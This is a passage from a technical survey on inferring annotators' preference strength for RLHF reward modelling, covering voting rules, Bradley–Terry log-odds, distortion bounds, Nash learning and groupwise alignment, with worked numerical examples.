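Charges have a different weakness if annotators coordinate. Suppose the ten annotators' utilities are amounts of money. If everyone is honest, B wins and nobody pays, since B would still win without any one of its supporters. But if all six A supporters claim a strength of 1, A wins by 6 to 3.6. Again nobody pays, because A would still win by 5 to 3.6 without any one of them. Drexl and Kleiner cite work by Bierbrauer and Hellwig identifying voting rules as the only ones that are both robust and safe from such coalitions.

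The case for charges is stronger under the weaker standard of honesty. In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) let people buy votes at a quadratic cost, so twice as many votes cost four times as much. Each person receives a rebate equal to the average of the others' payments, so no money leaves the group. As the group grows, this procedure approaches full efficiency, while majority voting loses a growing share of the possible gains if neither option is the favorite in advance.

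### Which assumptions a project meets

What a designer should do depends mainly on what the project team already knows about its annotators. The table applies to annotators who care about the result.

| What the designer knows | What the results support |
|---|---|
| There are two responses, and neither side is likely to care more | A majority vote |
| People who prefer a recognizable kind of response care more | A vote with a lower threshold for that response |
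| The outnumbered side usually cares more, whichever side it is | A majority vote if the majority is large, otherwise a coin toss |
| Certain annotators have more at stake | A vote that gives them more weight |
| There are three or more responses, and none is likely to be popular | A ranking, plus a question about how close the middle response is to the best |
| Annotators won't collude, and the developer can fund payments | Reports of strength with charges for changing the result |

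The first four options need only forced choices and are strategyproof for a single decision between two responses. The question about the middle response is safe only if annotators expect the others to be honest and know roughly how preferences are distributed, which hired contractors are unlikely to know.

None of these theorems covers ordinary reward-model training, because it uses each answer to score many responses. The theorems also treat each decision separately, although a designer can learn more about preference strength by linking many decisions under a shared budget. So although a majority vote may be the best honest way to choose between one pair of responses, a project that collects thousands of judgments from the same people can still do better.

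## Estimating one annotator's preference strength from repeated choices

People waver more when two options are close in value, so a designer might learn how strong an annotator's preference is by repeating a forced choice, without asking the annotator to report it. If an annotator chooses A over B 95% of the time, the preference is probably stronger than if they choose A 60% of the time.

### Origins of the idea

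The method comes from research on perception. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly judges which of two weights is heavier, or which of two handwriting samples is better, and is not allowed to answer "equal". An object's impression on the observer varies between occasions, so the observer sometimes gives different answers about the same pair. Thurstone assumed these impressions were normally distributed and converted the proportion of answers favoring one object into a distance on a scale. In the simplest version, two objects are one standard deviation apart if the observer chooses one of them 76% of the time.

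The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the model to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. They note that the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar results.

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu gave two conditions under which choice frequencies justify a scale of utility, which Ryan (2015) sets out in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*. The first is that, for any four options, someone chooses A over B at least as often as C over D if and only if they choose A over C at least as often as B over D. The second is that there are enough options to fill in intermediate win rates. For example, if A wins 60% of the time against one option and 90% against another, there must be some option against which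 it wins 75% of the time. When both conditions hold, the options can be assigned utilities such that a larger difference in utility always goes with a higher win rate, whatever the exact shape of the curve relating the two.

A designer could then rank an annotator's preferences by strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, this ranking determines the annotator's utilities apart from their zero point and unit.

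### From a win rate to a strength

The Bradley–Terry model gives a direct conversion:

1. Ask the annotator to compare A and B many times, far enough apart that they don't simply remember their last answer.
2. Calculate p, the share of comparisons that A wins.
3. Take the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Under the model, p equals σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). Taking the log-odds of p inverts σ and gives β(u(A) − u(B)), the sensitivity times the preference strength.

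The next table gives the results for 100 repetitions. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value.

| Win rate of A | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 100% | Infinite | Undefined |

If all ten annotators in the running example have a β of 5, each of the six who prefer A chooses it about 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. Each of the four who prefer B chooses it about 98.9% of the time, which gives log-odds of 4.5. The log-odds differ by a factor of nine, as do the preference strengths of 0.1 and 0.9. They add up to 3 for A and 18 for B, so the designer would select B even though no annotator stated a preference strength.

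The table also shows that the method measures strong preferences least precisely. With n repetitions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. If A wins 73 times out of 100, changing one answer to B lowers the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.94. If A wins 99 times, the same change lowers them from 4.6 to 3.9. Measuring a 99% preference as precisely as a 73% one takes about 2,000 repetitions instead of 100. With equal repetitions, the error is about the same fraction of the estimate for both preferences, but the error in a sum of utilities depends on the absolute errors. Thurstone warned that proportions of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable and gave them different weights.

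An annotator who gives the same answer every time gets an infinite estimate. This would happen often, since someone with a 99% chance of choosing one option each time has a 37% chance of choosing it 100 times in a row. In the running example, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the four B supporters gives the same answer every time. The designer can cap the estimates, but the cap then determines how much the strongest preferences count.

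Intermediate responses can help keep the estimates finite. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the estimates are finite if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one from the other group at least once. Suppose the true log-odds between A and B are 7, a win rate of 99.9%. Even with 500 direct comparisons, there is a 63% chance that B never wins, which would make the estimate infinite. If the designer finds four responses that divide the distance into five equal steps, the annotator will choose the better of two neighbors about 80% of the time. With 100 comparisons for each step, the sum of the five estimated log-odds has a standard error of about 0.56.

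This works because log-odds add in the Bradley–Terry model, which also makes the model testable. If an annotator chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each preference has log-odds of about 1. The log-odds for A over C should then be about 2, a win rate of 88%. If the annotator actually chooses A over C 99% of the time, the three log-odds do not fit on a single scale.

Getting enough independent answers is hard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of language model responses after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. An annotator who chose one response 80% of the time would agree with themselves equally often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Judgments of "slightly better" were less stable than judgments of "much better", as the method assumes. But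 with three days between sessions, collecting 100 answers for one pair would take about ten months, and the annotator's preference could change in that time.

### How reward models manage without repetitions

Since each pair in a real dataset usually gets only one label, a developer can't observe its win rate. A reward model trained on such data nevertheless assigns large differences to some pairs and small ones to others. In an appendix, Kaufmann and colleagues explain how these sizes can carry information about strength:

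1. The model converts each difference in reward into a probability that the annotator chooses the first response.
2. The training penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. If the true probability is 73%, predicting 73% gives an expected penalty of 0.58, compared with 0.62 for predicting 60% and 1.25 for predicting 99%.
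3. A neural network tends to give similar rewards to similar responses, so it can't easily fit every label separately. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of similar answers in which only one answer defines a technical term, and the answer with the definition wins 73 times. The network will predict roughly 73% for each of these pairs, as if an annotator had judged one pair 100 times.

Without the third step, training would not measure preference strength. Each pair has a single winner, so a network that could set every difference freely would keep lowering the penalty by increasing the differences without limit.

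Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated annotators with known utilities to test how much a reward model learns about preference strength this way. They measured the correlation between the true sizes of the utility differences and the sizes the model learned, where 0 means it learned nothing about strength and 1 means it learned strength perfectly. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training consistently scored above 0, even when the annotators never made mistakes. Wavering can't have supplied the information in that case, so the network probably inferred the sizes from which responses beat which others, helped by its tendency to treat similar responses alike.

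The researchers warn that strength learned this way can be weak and noisy. It also may not extend from one kind of task to another. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their answers don't show how much a better poem is worth relative to better code. If different annotators judge similar pairs, a win rate of 73% may reflect disagreement between people rather than one person's wavering.

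### Why a careful annotator looks like a passionate one

Even a perfectly measured win rate gives only the product of β and the difference in utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates this with simulated labels. Halving β has the same effect as halving every difference in utility, and either change lowers a 90% rate of correct labels to 75%. A designer who observes 75% therefore can't tell whether the annotator has a weak preference or answers carelessly.

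More repetitions don't solve this problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which each response has its own average reward and its own amount of noise. Multiplying all the rewards and noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale.

Suppose the six A supporters in the running example read every response carefully, while the four B supporters work in a hurry.

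| | Preference strength | β | Log-odds | Win rate of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Each of the four | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 86% |

The total log-odds are now 12 for A and 7.2 for B, so the designer would select A, the response with the lower average welfare. This happens whenever the sensitivity of the six is more than six times that of the four.

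A designer can separate sensitivity from strength by assuming that everyone has the same utilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a single reward function and a scale for the annotator's rationality. In its model, an annotator who wavers more than another on the same pair must be less sensitive. But the ten annotators want different things, so this assumption would remove the differences the designer wants to measure.

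A weaker assumption might be enough. The designer could give all ten annotators the same control pairs and assume that everyone's preferences on those pairs are equally strong. An annotator who picks the better response 90% of the time would then have twice the sensitivity of one who picks it 75% of the time, and the designer could divide each annotator's log-odds by their sensitivity. But it is difficult to find pairs that matter equally to everyone.

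One person's sensitivity can also vary between comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as fixed, and proposes adjusting it for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. Thurstone described the same difficulty with ambiguous objects in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), using three handwriting samples of increasing quality, where the better samples are also harder to judge. The second is judged better than the first 71% of the time, and the third is judged better than the second 71% of the time, but the gap in quality between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second. Thurstone doubted that samples of English composition would all be equally ambiguous, and there is little reason to expect chatbot responses to be.

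Annotators can also appear more sensitive on purpose. Someone who prefers A by 0.1 can choose A every time, which exaggerates the preference as much as reporting the maximum strength would. Measuring strength by counting repeated answers therefore removes the protection against exaggeration that made forced choices attractive.

### The spelling error and the dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum object to the Bradley–Terry model with two imagined comparisons. In the first, one response differs from the other only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response almost every time in both cases, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important, even though the second matters far more.

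In the economic model of *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. If two responses differ only by a spelling error, the difference in value is small, but so is the dissimilarity, so the ratio can still be large. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also describes models in which people choose more randomly when they have to weigh several unlike qualities against one another. An annotator may therefore waver between two long medical answers that contain different errors, even if choosing the wrong one would do serious harm.

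The same could happen in the running example if A differs from B only in one smoother sentence. The six might choose A almost every time and appear to care as much as the four. Ryan notes that this is a well-known weakness of models based on utility differences, since people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, however small the difference.

Whitfill and Slocum also offer two pieces of evidence from more than 25,000 judgments, in which five people stated how much they would pay for the better of two responses. The first is that the stated amounts clustered more tightly around the center than a logistic distribution would, with fewer extreme values. The researchers take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but the model does not imply that strengths follow a logistic distribution across pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward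 Learning* derives the logistic curve by adding random noise to one annotator's utilities for two given responses, so the curve describes how that annotator's answers vary on one pair. The distribution of strengths across many pairs depends on which pairs the researchers selected, and could have any shape.

The second piece of evidence is more relevant. The researchers trained one model on the stated amounts and another on the binary choices, then compared both models' estimated differences in reward with new stated amounts. The model trained on stated amounts had a 55.92% smaller mean squared error. This suggests that the stated amounts contain information that training on binary choices did not recover. But part of the gap may come from a difference in units, because training on binary choices does not fit the rewards to a monetary scale.

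### When there is no settled opinion

The log-odds method assumes that an annotator who chooses inconsistently has a fixed preference and reports it with some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no such preference. They searched PRISM for annotators who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical.

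| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| A genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

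These percentages cover only large inconsistencies. The researchers left out smaller changes, where ordinary noise around a stable opinion would mostly appear. The classification also depends on their judgment about what people could have opinions on. They treated a swing in ratings of a greeting as a sign of no opinion because a greeting seems to offer no basis for one. The annotators rated single responses, so the figures may not apply to forced choices.

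An annotator who has no preference between two greetings and picks at random will choose each about half the time, so the log-odds method will correctly estimate a preference strength near zero. But if the annotator has a habit, such as always choosing the response on the left, and the designer doesn't vary the order, the method will estimate an extremely strong preference where there is none.

Opinions formed on the spot cause a different error. Ryan describes a class of models in which a person's utilities change from one occasion to the next, and the person always chooses according to the current ones. Suppose an annotator usually sees a neutral answer as balanced and prefers it by 0.1, but one time in four sees it as evasive and prefers the alternative by 0.9. The neutral answer wins 75% of the time and gets positive log-odds of 1.1. On average, though, the alternative is better for this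 annotator by 0.15. The log-odds favor the neutral answer because the three mild preferences outnumber the strong one, just as the six annotators outnumbered the four.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that consistency was related to opinion in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in consistency. If forced choices show the same pattern, treating consistency as preference strength would give extra weight to people who see more harm, and the designer couldn't correct for this using annotators' backgrounds.

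### What log-odds can be used for

Log-odds remain useful for predicting choices, because a prediction requires only the product of sensitivity and utility difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that a developer can measure and reasonably train on. Thurstone called his scale "an artificial construct", defined its distances by how often an observer's judgments vary, and did not claim to measure welfare.

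A designer can use log-odds to estimate how often an annotator will prefer a new model's responses to an old one's, and to decide where to collect more labels. A pair near 50% needs many more answers than a pair near 99% before its direction is clear. Within one annotator's answers to similar questions, such as comparisons of short news summaries, β may be stable enough for the designer to infer that one preference is about twice as strong as another.

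Other decisions require the difference in utility by itself. To weigh the medical advice against the spelling error, a designer must know that the two comparisons were equally easy, or correct for any difference in difficulty. To weigh the four annotators against the six, the designer must know how sensitive each group is and assume that their utilities share a scale. Choice frequencies can't provide this information, however many times the annotators repeat their answers.

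## Estimating average preference strength from a mixed population

Real datasets usually contain only one answer from each person, or a few answers about different pairs, so a developer can't see how consistent any one person is. The win rate pooled across many people can still reflect preference strength, because people with weak preferences often choose the option they like less.

Suppose the designer draws annotators from a large population with the same mix as the ten in the running example. In this population, 60% prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. Each person compares A and B once, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 5. As in the previous section, the A supporters then choose A about 62.2% of the time, and the B supporters choose it about 1.1% of the time. A's win rate is

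0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.011 ≈ 0.38.

B, the response with the higher average welfare, wins about 62% of the comparisons even though most people prefer A. Nobody had to report the strength of their preference or answer twice.

### Why inconsistency helps

The result depends on β. The last column of the table below compares how far a B supporter and an A supporter each move the win rate from 50%.

| β | A supporters choose A | B supporters choose B | A's win rate | Influence of a B supporter relative to an A supporter |
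|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 71% | 43% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 62% | 98.9% | 38% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.99% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 53% | 1.3 |

When β times the difference in utility is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and the probability of choosing A is roughly 1/2 + β(u(A) − u(B))/4. If this were exact for everyone, the pooled win rate would be 1/2 plus β/4 times the difference in average welfare, so A would win more than half of the comparisons if and only if its average welfare was higher. A preference nine times as strong as another would have nine times the influence, and at β = 1 the ratio of their influence is already close to nine.

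The curve flattens because no one can choose B more than 100% of the time. At β = 5 the B supporters have almost reached this limit, while the A supporters are still far from it, so raising β further helps only A. A wins more than half of the comparisons once its supporters choose it more than five sixths of the time, since 0.6 × 5/6 is one half. This happens at β = 10 × ln 5, or about 16. As β rises further, A's win rate approaches 60%, its share of a majority vote, and the information about preference strength disappears.

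Making annotators more consistent can therefore make the result worse. A project that dismisses people who contradict themselves, or trains them to notice small differences, could turn B's lead into a lead for A. But very inconsistent annotators have to make many more comparisons. At β = 0.1, A's win rate is 49.3%, and the designer needs about 18,000 comparisons before the gap from 50% is twice its standard error, compared with about 60 at β = 5.

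The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same β. With the careful A supporters (β = 20) and hurried B supporters (β = 2) from the previous section, A wins 59% of the comparisons.

### Different populations, identical data

Many different populations could produce a 38% win rate for A. At β = 5, A would also win about 38% of the time if everyone preferred B by 0.1. Replacing A with B would then raise average welfare by 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the mixed population. Collecting more single answers can't distinguish the two cases, because each new answer has the same chance of favoring A in both. This matters if choosing B here makes the model worse on another prompt, since the designer doesn't know how large a loss there would be worth accepting.

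It can be impossible to tell from comparisons even which response has the higher average welfare. Suppose 20% of people value response X at 1 and response Y at 0, while the other 80% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. At β = 5, each response wins about half of the comparisons, although X has an average welfare of 0.20 and Y only 0.08. If the values of X and Y were swapped, the designer would still see a roughly even split, but Y would be the better response. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the curve relating utility differences to choices is not a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise shows that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

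An even split can also mean that nobody cares, or that half the population strongly prefers one response and half strongly prefers the other. In both cases the two responses have equal average welfare, so a designer who looks only at the average can pick either one. But in the second case, either choice leaves half the people badly off, and the designer may want to seek a compromise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a closely related ambiguity, in which disagreement in binary data may reflect lasting differences between people, a lack of preference that the forced choice conceals, or both.

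### How much welfare the ambiguity can cost

Gölz and colleagues work out the largest loss that this ambiguity can cause, measured by distortion. They assume that every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the classical bounds, their results don't require every annotator's utilities to add up to the same total, so one annotator can have much more at stake than another.

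Their main tool is a pair of straight lines that enclose the logistic curve. Write W(x) for the average welfare of response x, and P(x over y) for its pooled win rate against y. The upper bound is

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) W(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) W(y).

The proof looks at one person at a time:

1. If the person prefers x by d, their probability of choosing x exceeds one half by at most βd/4, because the curve is steepest at zero and then bends downward.
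2. If the person prefers y by d, their probability of choosing x falls below one half by at least (σ(β) − 1/2)d. This is the straight line between no preference and the strongest possible one, and the curve lies on the far side of it.
3. The first slope, β/4, is at least as large as the second, and utilities are never negative. In both cases, the person's probability minus one half is therefore at most (β/4)u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2)u(y).
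4. Averaging over everyone gives the bound, since a straight line turns individual utilities into average welfare.

Swapping x and y gives the corresponding lower bound. At β = 5, the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. In the running example, A's actual win rate is 37.8%, and the upper bound is 39.7%.

Now suppose x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The left side of the bound is then zero or more, so W(y) can be at most W(x) multiplied by the ratio of the two slopes, which is

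(β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With only two responses, this factor limits how much welfare a designer can lose by choosing the one with more wins. It is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5, 5.00 at β = 10 and 10 at β = 20. The value at β = 20 is consistent with A winning although B has six times A's welfare.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a smaller factor for every number of responses. Their construction extends the example with X and Y. One response is worth 1 to a minority and nothing to the majority. Every other response is worth a small amount ε to the majority and nothing to the minority. They set the size of the minority so that either response is equally likely to win any comparison.

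The designer then cannot tell which response is special. With N responses, any method must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less, and that one could be the special response. In that case, when N is large, the method almost always selects an ordinary response. At β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the special response has 2.48 times the average welfare of the others. The ratio approaches 2.53 as ε shrinks toward zero, because the weakest preferences fall on the steepest part of the curve and so have the most influence relative to their size.

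The researchers illustrate the factor with someone who picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which gives a β of about 4.6 and a factor of 2.34. They call this a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The factor doesn't grow with the number of responses, but it still allows a method to lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

### Where standard RLHF does worse

Standard reward-model training doesn't reach this limit. Because it ranks responses by their Borda scores, it may choose between two responses mainly by how each compares with a third. The next table gives the worst-case distortion when the policy can move any distance from the starting model.

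| β | Best guarantee of any method | Standard RLHF, at least | Standard RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The upper limit is the square of the best guarantee. The proof uses the straight-line bound twice, first to compare the selected response with a typical one and then to compare the typical one with the best. For large β, the known lower limit grows in proportion to β and the known upper limit in proportion to β².

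A simplified version of the researchers' construction, at β = 5, shows how the indirect comparison goes wrong.

| Share of people | Utility of D | Utility of E | Utility of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average welfare | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

D wins 50.3% of its comparisons with E, and F wins 50.9% of its own. If almost every comparison in the dataset includes E, F gets the highest reward. But D's average welfare is about three times F's, and D would beat F 58% of the time if annotators compared the two directly.

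Standard RLHF usually limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, which can make the loss far larger. Gölz and colleagues show that under this limit, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their example below uses β = 10.

| Share of people | Utility of G | Utility of H | Utility of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

J beats both of the others more than 99.9% of the time. H beats J in 0.050% of their comparisons because a tiny group loves it, while G beats J in only 0.035%. If nearly all the comparisons include J, H therefore gets a higher reward than G. This matters only if the policy can't switch to J. Suppose the starting model writes G and H about equally often and almost never writes J. The limit on drift then lets the policy shift between G and H but doesn't let it make J common. Training favors H, whose average welfare is about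 1/220 of G's. Annotators would prefer G over H in 73% of direct comparisons, but the dataset contains hardly any such comparisons.

The example relies on a dataset full of responses that the starting model almost never writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analyze RLHF with clipped rewards, where training cuts off extreme values. When the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's own responses, distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. They also find that some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but that it stays fairly moderate unless the difference is extreme. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and should be more careful about reusing a dataset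 built from other models.

The distortion of RLHF also depends on how responses are paired. If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous models' responses. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and in the worst case its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

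### How Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids indirect comparisons because it uses win rates directly instead of giving each response a single reward. It is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of their comparisons.

Such a policy always exists because finding it means solving a symmetric game. Two players each choose a policy, and the winner is the one whose policy gives the response people prefer. Since both players have the same options, neither can be sure of winning more than half the time, and game theory guarantees that each has a strategy that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other does. If three responses beat one another in a circle by equal margins, this strategy gives each of them a third of the time. Voting theorists call this strategy a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain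 that developers approximate it for language models through self-play, in which the policy trains against responses from its own earlier versions.

The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any possible opponent, including the policy with the highest average welfare. The straight-line bound then gives the welfare guarantee that, at β = 5, the best policy has at most 2.53 times the welfare of the NLHF policy. The proof uses the bound only once, so the factor isn't squared. The argument still holds with a limit on drift, because both policies are subject to the same limit.

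In the examples above, NLHF would choose D, which beats both E and F. Under the limit on drift, it would favor G over H. It still needs a reasonable estimate of the win rate between G and H, so a dataset with few direct comparisons of the two remains a problem. If every pair has many comparisons, the guarantee holds no matter how unevenly the comparisons are spread across pairs.

NLHF has the best possible worst case, but it isn't better for every population. With two responses and no limit on drift, it selects the same response as standard RLHF. In the running example, both select B when β is 5 and A when β is 20.

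### Serving different groups

All these methods are used to find one policy for everyone, but a chatbot may have information about the person it is answering, such as their settings or earlier conversations. In the running example, suppose the designer can identify the people who don't know the technical terms in A. Giving them B and everyone else A produces an average welfare of 0.42, compared with 0.36 if everyone gets B. The designer then only needs to know which response each group prefers, not how strongly.

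Real groups overlap, which makes this harder. One user might be a nurse, a beginner and a French speaker. Ten such groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and training a separate policy for each would leave little data for most of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes an algorithm called GLHF that needs one comparison per user. It keeps a distribution over responses for each group, combines the distributions of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's answer.

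With enough data, GLHF gives every group the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. At β = 5, the best single policy for a group can have at most 2.53 times the welfare that its members get under GLHF. Adding groups requires few extra comparisons, since the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. For the same accuracy, however, a group that makes up 1% of users needs a dataset about ten times as large as one that makes up 10%.

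No method can improve on this factor if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences. But Brodkey and colleagues prove a better guarantee for groups whose members largely agree. It depends on the shortfall, which is the extra welfare members would get on average if each received their own favorite response instead of one from the group's best single policy. Ignoring estimation error, the group's welfare is below that of its best single policy by at most the shortfall times (the factor − 1).

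If we treat the running example's whole population as one group, the average utility is 0.42 for people's favorites and 0.36 for the best single response, so the shortfall is 0.06. At β = 5, the guaranteed welfare is 0.36 − 1.53 × 0.06, or about 0.27, compared with 0.14 under the general guarantee. If everyone in a group has the same favorite and the policy can choose it, the shortfall and the loss are both zero.

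Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Because the researchers simulated the choices, the experiment doesn't show whether real choices between coffees would reveal as much as the simulated ones.

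### What a second answer reveals

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish populations that have about the same win rate. Suppose the designer asks everyone to compare A and B twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. At β = 5, the A supporters give the same answer both times in 53% of cases and the B supporters in 98%, so the overall rate of agreement is 71%. If everyone instead preferred B by 0.1, the win rate would be about the same, but only 53% would give the same answer twice.

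For a single pair, two answers still don't determine the whole distribution of preference strengths, since different distributions can produce the same win rate and the same rate of agreement. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show that a designer can determine the rest by asking about varied pairs. They assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of known features, that each person's squared weights add up to 1, and that the designer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of the features. With a large sample, two comparisons per person are then enough to recover the population's distribution of weights. This also holds when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

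Ge and colleagues prove that if annotators never choose against their preferences, even one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. The information about strength comes from people's willingness to trade one feature for another. Suppose A and B differ in one feature, and the designer also asks about pairs that differ in a second. In this model, A's supporters would give up A's advantage for an improvement in the second feature about one tenth as large as the difference between A and B, while B's supporters would need an improvement about twice as large as that difference. If the designer varies the pairs, the win rates reflect how much each side cares about the first feature relative to the second.

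This is consistent with the impossibility results because it relies on the assumption about squared weights, which gives everyone the same overall amount at stake. Someone who cared ten times as much about every feature would make the same choices, so the result doesn't help a designer who suspects that the B supporters have more to lose than the A supporters.

One comparison per person also can't show which issues divide people. In an example from Ge and colleagues, half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite. People then split evenly on every pair, whatever the weights are. A second comparison from each person shows which answers go together, so the designer can look for responses that don't divide the two halves.

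To use this information, a developer has to know which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets usually don't keep annotator identifiers. Keeping them would take little extra work, because annotators often judge many pairs anyway.

The developer also needs a method that uses the links between answers, and that method may have to select a response that loses by majority. Gölz and colleagues prove that their limit still applies, however many comparisons each person makes, to any method that gives a response at most a 1/N chance of being selected when it loses to every other response by majority. Both RLHF and NLHF have this property. In the running example at β = 20, a designer who wants the higher average welfare must select B even though it loses 53% of its comparisons.

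Another option is to show each annotator three responses and ask for the best one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which utilities are normally distributed across people, and people who like one response may also tend to like certain others. The paper proves that choices among three responses can reveal these correlations, which binary comparisons can't.

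For example, suppose three responses are equally good on average and each wins half of its comparisons with the others. If people's utilities for the three are unrelated, each will be the favorite of a third of the annotators. If two are near-copies, the third will be the favorite of half the annotators, and the copies will share the other half. A developer who knows this can avoid treating two versions of the same answer as independent evidence of what people like.

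The method recovers the average utilities and the correlations but, as with repeated choices, not the zero point or unit of utility. The assumption of a normal distribution is a bigger limitation for the running example. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal, and the response that most people prefer always has the higher average welfare. The model therefore rules out a mild majority facing a passionate minority, regardless of the data.

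### Feigned consistency

The pooled win rate of A and B reflects preference strength only because A's supporters sometimes choose B, and they can hide this inconsistency by always choosing A. If they all do, A's win rate at β = 5 rises from 38% to 60%, and A wins. A would still win, with 53%, if only two thirds of them did this. B's supporters can't offset the change because they already choose B almost every time.

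As with repeated answers from one annotator, any rule that treats consistency as a sign of strength rewards people who feign strong preferences. This is harder to detect than an extreme rating, because the annotator always picks the response they really prefer. The A supporters may not intend to mislead anyone, since taking more care over each answer has the same effect.

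## Other ways to collect preference strength, and how each can be exaggerated

Inferring strength from forced choices takes either many repetitions or strong assumptions about the population. A designer who finds the loss in welfare too large can collect more than a choice: a grade, an amount of money, a share of a limited budget, or the time the annotator took to answer. Each carries some information about strength, but annotators can use any of them to overstate it.

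### Graded comparisons

The smallest change to a forced choice is to add a few options for how much better the chosen response is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators said whether the better response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3. Annotators could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

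The training penalty then has to depend on the grade, m. Let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The last two columns of the table show how strongly a single label pushes the two rewards apart when they are equal.

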